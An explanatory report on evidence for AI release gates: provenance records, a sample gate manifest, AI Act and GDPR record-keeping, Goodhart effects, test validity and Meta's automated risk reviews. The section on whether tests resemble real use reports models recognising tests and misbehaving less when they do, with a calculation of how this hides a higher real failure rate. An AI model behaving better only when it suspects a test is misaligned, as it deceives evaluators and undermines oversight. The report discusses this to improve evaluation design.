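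A bill of materials for an AI system lists what went into it, including the base model, datasets and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. If someone discovers poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company can use these lists to quickly find which of its models used that dataset. The list only helps if it is complete, and a supplier may not know, or want to reveal, what its own base model contains.

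### Atlas and its seven requirements

Atlas, from Intel Labs, combines several of these tools to follow a model from its data to its deployment. Its design has seven requirements:

1. Verifiers can detect any tampering with a file.
2. Every step that transforms a model produces a signed record.
3. Verifiers can trace the model's history and detect missing or reordered steps.
4. The system isolates the work from people without permission.
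5. Producers control who can read their data and models.
6. The framework works with any machine-learning pipeline.
7. It adds little computation and storage.

The first three could be acceptance criteria almost as they stand, since a tester can alter a file or skip a step and check whether Atlas detects the change. "Little computation" still needs a numeric limit before it can be tested.

Atlas runs a small program beside the training job that hashes everything that goes in or comes out. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the operator of the computer can't easily read or change. The processor measures the software in that area and signs the measurement with a key. At the end, the program signs a record that contains the hashes, the measurement and the hashes of the records for the inputs. Those last hashes link the records in a chain back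 to the original data. A verifier can follow the chain without receiving the data, so the data can stay confidential.

In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, and caching cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two small jobs, fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. They acknowledge that GPU support is still a gap. Developers train large language models on thousands of GPUs, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow that training. The chain also records bad data as faithfully as good data, so if a producer starts with poisoned examples, Atlas can prove only that the model was trained on them.

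### A sample gate record

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a record for individual gates. At each stage of a model's life, three gates check measured performance, legal and procedural duties, and environmental limits. Each run produces a manifest with an audit number, the metric, its value and threshold, the decision, the location of the evidence, the time and the signer's key. The paper reports no quantitative results, and its plan to measure false blocks and false passes on 150 changes and 40 incidents had not yet been carried out.

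The proposal puts the commit, the model ID and the file hashes in separate messages between the gate and the pipeline. A company that files only the manifest therefore can't tell which model passed. There is also no field for the seed, the dataset hash or the version of the scoring model. A record for the insurer's advice rule could combine the manifest with those messages and fill the gaps. The lines with an asterisk are additions to Catapang's fields:

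```
audit_id:       0417
stage:          deploy
gate:           metric
requirement:    advice rule, version 3                  *
metric:         disallowed answers in 473 prompts
value:          1
threshold:      1
direction:      at most                                 *
decision:       pass
timestamp:      2026-11-30T14:05:00Z
signer:         release-service-key-7

commit_id:      9b1c4e2
model_id:       full ID from the provider, no alias
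weights hash:   not available, hosted model             *
fingerprint:    fp_60d1                                 *
instructions:   sha256 5e07...                          *
prompt set:     sha256 c41d...                          *
seed:           20261130, chosen before the run         *
libraries:      sha256 of the list of versions          *
scoring:        nurses, marking rules version 5         *
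evidence:       results-0417.csv, sha256 88fa...
delete after:   2027-05-30                              *
```

The direction is included because a threshold of 1 could be a minimum or a maximum. This ambiguity caused the mistake in Maiorano's pseudocode. Writing "not available" beside the weights hash is better than leaving the line out, because it shows an auditor that the insurer can't prove which weights it tested.

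### Logs and documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires a system in use to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can recognise when it becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and can monitor how it works after release.

The article lists specific events to log only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires something different.

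Annex IV covers the technical documentation, which the provider has to write before the system goes on the market. Several of its items correspond to lines in the sample record:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- the versions of relevant software, and the hardware on which the system should run
- any pre-trained models or tools from other companies, and how the provider used them
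- where the training data came from and how the provider selected it
- the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The list doesn't mention seeds or hashes, and it doesn't require tests to be repeatable. A provider of recruitment software could probably comply with a signed PDF that gives an error rate and a version number. But if a rejected applicant sues in year eight, the provider will have trouble showing that "version 4.2" in the PDF is the software that rejected them, unless the signed report also includes a hash of that software.

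The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry for health insurance covers systems that assess people's risk or set their prices. The six months in the sample record are therefore the insurer's own choice.

### When the record contains personal data

A good record can conflict with the principle of collecting only what is needed. The test prompts may include real customer messages, and the answers may contain details the model memorised. The record may also name the nurses who marked the answers and the manager who signed the release. Annex IV requires signatures, so a provider can't solve this by removing every name.

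Hashing the names or policy numbers doesn't make them anonymous. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and a laptop can hash all of them within minutes and find the match. Hashing a long message is safer because nobody can guess it word for word. But anyone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that it was in the test set.

Under the GDPR, data that someone can link back to a person with additional information, such as a key, is "pseudonymised", not anonymous. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned an EU agency that had passed people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers that only the agency could trace back to them. The court held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people, but that it was still personal data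 for the agency, which had the key. The GDPR may therefore not apply to an outside auditor who receives the insurer's coded logs, but it still applies to the insurer.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt that change. A team designing its records now should assume that a hashed identifier is personal data for whoever can reverse it.

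Erasure is harder to reconcile with a permanent record. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand the deletion of their data in many situations. An organisation may keep data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, but only what is necessary for that purpose. A provider that could have tested with invented messages will struggle to argue that it needs the real ones for ten years. A company can also hardly rely on an AI Act duty that doesn't apply yet.

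In its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the EDPB advises against putting personal data on a record that nobody can change if that conflicts with data protection principles. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to delete the data. Sigstore's public log raises the same problem, because a person who signs with an email account leaves that address in the log permanently. A company can avoid this by letting its build service sign under the service's own identity and keeping the approver's name in an internal file.

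Several designs make the conflict manageable:

- The team tests with invented messages where it can, and puts only counts, versions and hashes in the permanent record.
- It keeps the prompts and answers in a separate store with a deletion date, as in the sample record.
- It encrypts each customer's messages with a separate key and destroys the key on request. This also reaches backups, but it depends on nobody having copied the key.
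- It adds a long random number to each message before hashing it, and stores that number only beside the message. Once the team deletes both, nobody can match the remaining hash to the message by guessing.

The last design works well with a Merkle tree. Suppose all 473 prompts for the advice rule came from real customers, and one of them asks the insurer to delete her message. With a single hash for the whole file, deleting the message would make the record useless because the remaining file would no longer match the hash. With one hash per message, the insurer can delete her message and its random number and leave its hash in the tree. An auditor can then confirm that the other 472 prompts are unchanged and that exactly one is missing. Nobody can repeat the original run after the deletion, but a new run on the 472 prompts should reproduce the result within error.

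## What a passed gate proves

Even a complete record shows only that the insurer's assistant passed its gate on a certain day. Someone who concludes from this that the insurer respects the principle "do not give dangerous medical advice" relies on six premises:

1. The requirement captures the principle.
2. The metric measures the requirement.
3. The tests resemble real use.
4. There were enough tests.
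5. The tested system is the one now running.
6. A failed gate really stops a release.

The last premise matters even when a build passes, because a team that can lower the threshold can always make the build pass.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 90% sure that each premise is true can be only about 53% sure that all six are true if the premises are independent, and as little as 40% sure if they are not. If a premise is false, the insurer may still be respecting the principle, but passing the gate is poor evidence that it is.

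### Can a rule capture the principle?

The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued in 2014 that engineers cannot hard-code privacy law. The EU was then drafting the GDPR, and its duty of privacy by design could be read to mean that companies should build the legal rules into their software. Koops and Leenes found five complications with this reading and rejected it. The basic difficulty is that the law often requires balancing interests, which depends on facts a programmer doesn't have when writing the code. They thought it might be more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems.

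*Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) builds on this argument with a prototype toy robot. The robot roams a family's home, takes pictures every few seconds and plays a song when it recognises a child. Some of the law is easy to encode. A child can consent without a parent from the age of 15 in France and 13 in Belgium, so the robot can look up the age for the country it is in. It is much harder to encode whether the maker has a "legitimate interest" in scanning a person's face to check for their consent, because the answer depends partly on what the family could reasonably expect.

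Rules that are clear on their own can also conflict. To notice when a child becomes old enough to consent, the robot's maker probably has to store a date of birth, which data minimisation discourages. And a company can follow a clear rule and still break the law. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues cite the Greek data protection authority's €150,000 fine against PwC. The company had asked its employees to consent to the processing of their data, but it was relying on a different legal ground that it hadn't told them about. PwC would have passed a gate that checked for a consent form in every employee's file.

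A gate can enforce the settled parts of the law and send the rest to people. Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025) designed such a system in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*. Suppose an insurer wants to use old claims to detect fraud. A privacy expert records the purpose, the legal basis and whether the insurer has informed its customers. The system combines these judgements with general GDPR rules, such as the list of possible legal bases. If the use is lawful under those rules, the system authorises access to the data. If not, the expert has to reconsider. The judgements also expire, so someone has to review them periodically.

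This seems the right division of labour, but it has limits. The design covers only the GDPR's purpose-limitation principle and rules on lawfulness, and its developers left the program's interaction with the experts to future work. It also needs experts. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 30 developers the description of a fitness app with ten privacy issues. The developers had ten minutes each with their own knowledge, the web and ChatGPT, and struggled with all three. ChatGPT's answers were clear but often generic, and missed issues specific to the app. The study used a GPT-4 model, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, a company that sends the open questions back to its developers has not really answered Koops and Leenes.

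### Does the metric measure the requirement?

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts look for this in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost all had a weakness somewhere:

- About 22% did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the rest, nearly half were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness".
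- More than a quarter chose at least some of their questions because they were easy to obtain. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, have convenient numbers, so they don't predict how a model handles awkward ones.
- About 21% required a particular output format, so a model could lose points for the format alone.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
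- Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The review also covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not companies' own gates. But companies borrow these benchmarks, and according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report the scores as if they were the capabilities themselves.

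A model can also score well without the ability that a benchmark is meant to test. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions, so a model might rely on those features instead.

A metric that starts out valid can become less so once people aim for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the insurer's developers write 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keep the one with the best safety score. The score *M* is the sum of real safety, *Q*, and something else that the scoring happens to reward, *E*, such as a reassuring sentence about seeing a doctor. If *Q* and *E* vary independently and follow bell curves, the expected share of a gain in *M* that comes from real safety is

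Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

If the versions have a standard deviation of one point in *Q* and two points in *E*, that share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. On average, the highest-scoring of 20 versions will then score about 4.2 points above the mean but be only about 0.8 points safer. Unlike overfitting to a test set, this problem wouldn't show up on new questions, because the scoring would reward the reassuring sentence there too.

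Even without cheating, the developers in this example widen the gap between the score and real safety when they try more versions and pick the one with the highest score.

The insurer can limit the damage by keeping a second measure that nobody optimizes for. For example, the medical director could read 50 random answers a month without the marking rules and keep the results from the developers. If the gate's score keeps rising but the director's opinion of the answers doesn't improve, the metric needs fixing. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what a benchmark leaves out and scoring the parts of a broad concept separately. The metric will still be imperfect, but it only has to be good enough around the gate's threshold.

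### Do the tests resemble real use?

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones. The insurer's prompts probably have the same weakness. A test prompt is usually short and clear, while a real customer may mention a new symptom in the ninth message of an argument about a bill.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 researchers found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. In other experiments that year, some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and they misbehaved less in those cases. In November 2026 OpenAI listed this problem among the weaknesses of its own alignment tests. Recognition alone doesn't invalidate a result, because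 the model may still behave as it always does, but the tester can't assume that it behaves the same way in the test and in use.

Suppose the assistant gives disallowed answers to 0.2% of prompts when the model recognises a test and to 3% otherwise. If it recognises nine out of ten test prompts, its expected failure rate in the test is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%,

less than half the insurer's limit. With customers, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate is close to 3%. Adding test prompts would make matters worse, because the longer the test, the more reliably an assistant with a measured rate of 0.48% passes it.

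More realistic tests help, such as OpenAI's replays of real coding sessions, but a better model may also distinguish those from real use. This is the main argument for monitoring after release, when the conversations are real. But monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. If 3% of answers are bad, 200,000 messages a month means 6,000 bad answers in the first month. If the insurer first releases the assistant to 1% of its customers, there will be about 60 bad answers among 2,000, and a nurse can read all 2,000 in a working week. The nurse will be reading customers' health data, so this review also needs a legal basis and a deletion date.

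Monitoring can also cover what a test of the assistant alone leaves out, because safety is a property of the whole system, including the customer who acts on the answer.

### Were there enough tests, and of the right system?

These two premises are the easiest to check, because statistical methods give the number of tests a threshold needs, and comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed. The first is hardest to check for rare disasters. No practical number of tests can rule out a one-in-a-million failure, so the team has to restrict what the system can do instead. The second is hardest to check for hosted models, because the insurer can't hash their weights.

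### Does a failure stop the release?

A gate's false-pass rate means little if people often release builds that it has blocked. The insurer's cheapest rule from the earlier cost calculation uses 300 prompts and allows one failure. If 900 of 1,000 builds are good, the gate blocks about 110 of the good builds and 98 of the 100 bad ones. A blocked build is therefore slightly more likely to be good than bad, so a manager can make a plausible case for waiving almost any block. If managers waive half of the blocks without being able to tell which are mistaken, 49 bad builds reach customers through waivers and two by passing the gate.

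Banning waivers would be a mistake, though, because some of the 110 good builds may contain urgent safety repairs, and a manager who investigates each block can do better than chance. It helps if the person who grants a waiver isn't responsible for the launch date and has to write down a reason and an expiry date. The company should also count its waivers, because a gate that people waive half the time needs a better test or a stricter manager.

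A lowered threshold is harder to detect than a waiver because the record shows an ordinary pass. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues recommend "softcoding", which means keeping thresholds and other rules outside the program, where people can inspect and change them. This makes it easier to keep up with the law, but also easier to weaken a limit just before a launch. A threshold can be changed for legitimate reasons, such as finding that the old one blocked too many good builds. A sensible safeguard is never to apply a new threshold to a build that the old one has already blocked.

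Commercial pressure encourages both waivers and lower thresholds, because a delay hurts the team while a bad release mostly harms customers. OpenAI resisted this pressure at least once, when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside regulator can help, but only if the company can't choose how strictly to carry out the required checks.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review product updates for privacy since 2012, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. People at Meta carried out nearly all of these reviews and could delay a release. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, adds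 that the plan included sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details. It told Fortune that it uses technology for "low-risk decisions" and relies on human expertise for "novel or complex issues". Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some automation could help but that pushing it too far would make reviews worse. Another interviewee argued that a company needs more AI, checked by people, to get both speed and quality. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, from the US privacy group EPIC, objected more fundamentally that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are social as well as technical.

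Meta has since gone ahead with much of this. In October 2025 it reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo from Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describing a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. In March 2026 Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was now at the core of the programme, which conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. The AI fills in forms, finds the applicable requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does "a first pass" and experts double-check it. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

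Much of this is reasonable. A review during development can change a design more cheaply than one just before launch, and a program applies a settled rule more consistently than hundreds of reviewers. Van Binsbergen and colleagues propose roughly the same division of labour. But it depends on the AI sorting risks correctly. If the AI classes a new kind of risk as routine, the experts may give it only a quick look. The feature that let people find friends by phone number, which later cost Meta €265 million, could easily have looked routine.

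To judge whether the double-checking works, an outsider would need to know how often experts overturn the AI's decision, and how often a full manual review of a random sample finds something that both the AI and the experts missed. Protti reports faster and more accurate reviews but gives neither figure. It is also unclear who would require a better answer. Meta's lawyer has told a federal judge that the court, not the Federal Trade Commission, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

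### The six premises for a 30-day deletion rule

A support desk allows no customer message to be older than 30 days, and its latest nightly count of older messages was zero.

The requirement captures the principle only in part, because someone chose the 30-day period. A gate can enforce that period while a named person reconsiders it once a year. The greater danger is that nobody sets a period at all, which was one of the ten issues in Horstmann and colleagues' fitness app.

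The metric is nearly the same as the requirement, since a message's age is the time since it arrived. It can still mislead when engineers are under pressure to meet it. If they move old messages to a new database and the move resets the arrival dates, the count drops to zero even though nothing was deleted.

The remaining premises are well supported. The count runs on the live database, so the test conditions are those of real use, and there is no model that could behave differently during the count. It covers every message in the listed stores, so sample size is not a concern. It also examines the running system directly, so nobody has to prove that a tested copy matches it.

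A nightly count can't stop a release, but it can trigger an alarm. The company can also add a block where programs read the data. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta applies at this point. For the support desk, such a control could prevent programs from reading any message older than 30 days, even if the deletion job has failed.

So a count of zero is strong evidence that the listed stores hold no message more than 30 days past its recorded arrival date.

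### The six premises for a ban on dangerous advice

The insurer's assistant has given one disallowed answer in 473 prompts, which is a pass.

Here the requirement is already weaker than the principle, because it allows 1% of answers to be dangerous while the principle allows none. The assistant can therefore pass its gate and still break the ban every day. The written rules also can't anticipate every situation. Suppose a customer with epilepsy has run out of tablets and asks what to do. An assistant that refuses to discuss medicines follows the rules, but the customer may go without the tablets and have a seizure. A good answer depends on how many doses the customer has missed and whether a pharmacy is open. Koops and Leenes thought code could not make this kind of judgement in context.

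The metric depends on nurses applying those rules. After a few months of development against this metric, the assistant may have become better at avoiding the forbidden phrases than at avoiding danger. The prompts are also tidier than real messages, and the model may detect that they are a test. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about next month's conversations than the nightly count is about tomorrow's messages.

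There were enough tests to check the 1% limit on this set of prompts. It is less certain that the system tested is the one in use, because the insurer rents the model. If the assistant had given two disallowed answers, the gate would have blocked the launch, even if sales staff had already announced it and someone could call the deciding answer borderline. The medical director would then need the authority to refuse the launch.

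The pass is therefore evidence that, on prompts like these, this version rarely gives answers the nurses would disallow. The gate is useful because it would probably catch a bad change to the instructions. To get closer to a ban on disallowed answers, the insurer has to narrow what the assistant may do, for instance by letting it answer only from approved texts about cover and having it pass every question about symptoms or medicines to a nurse. A gate can then test whether the assistant hands over those questions, which is easier to mark than whether its advice is dangerous. The assistant will still miss some of them, so the insurer needs to keep reading a sample of real conversations.
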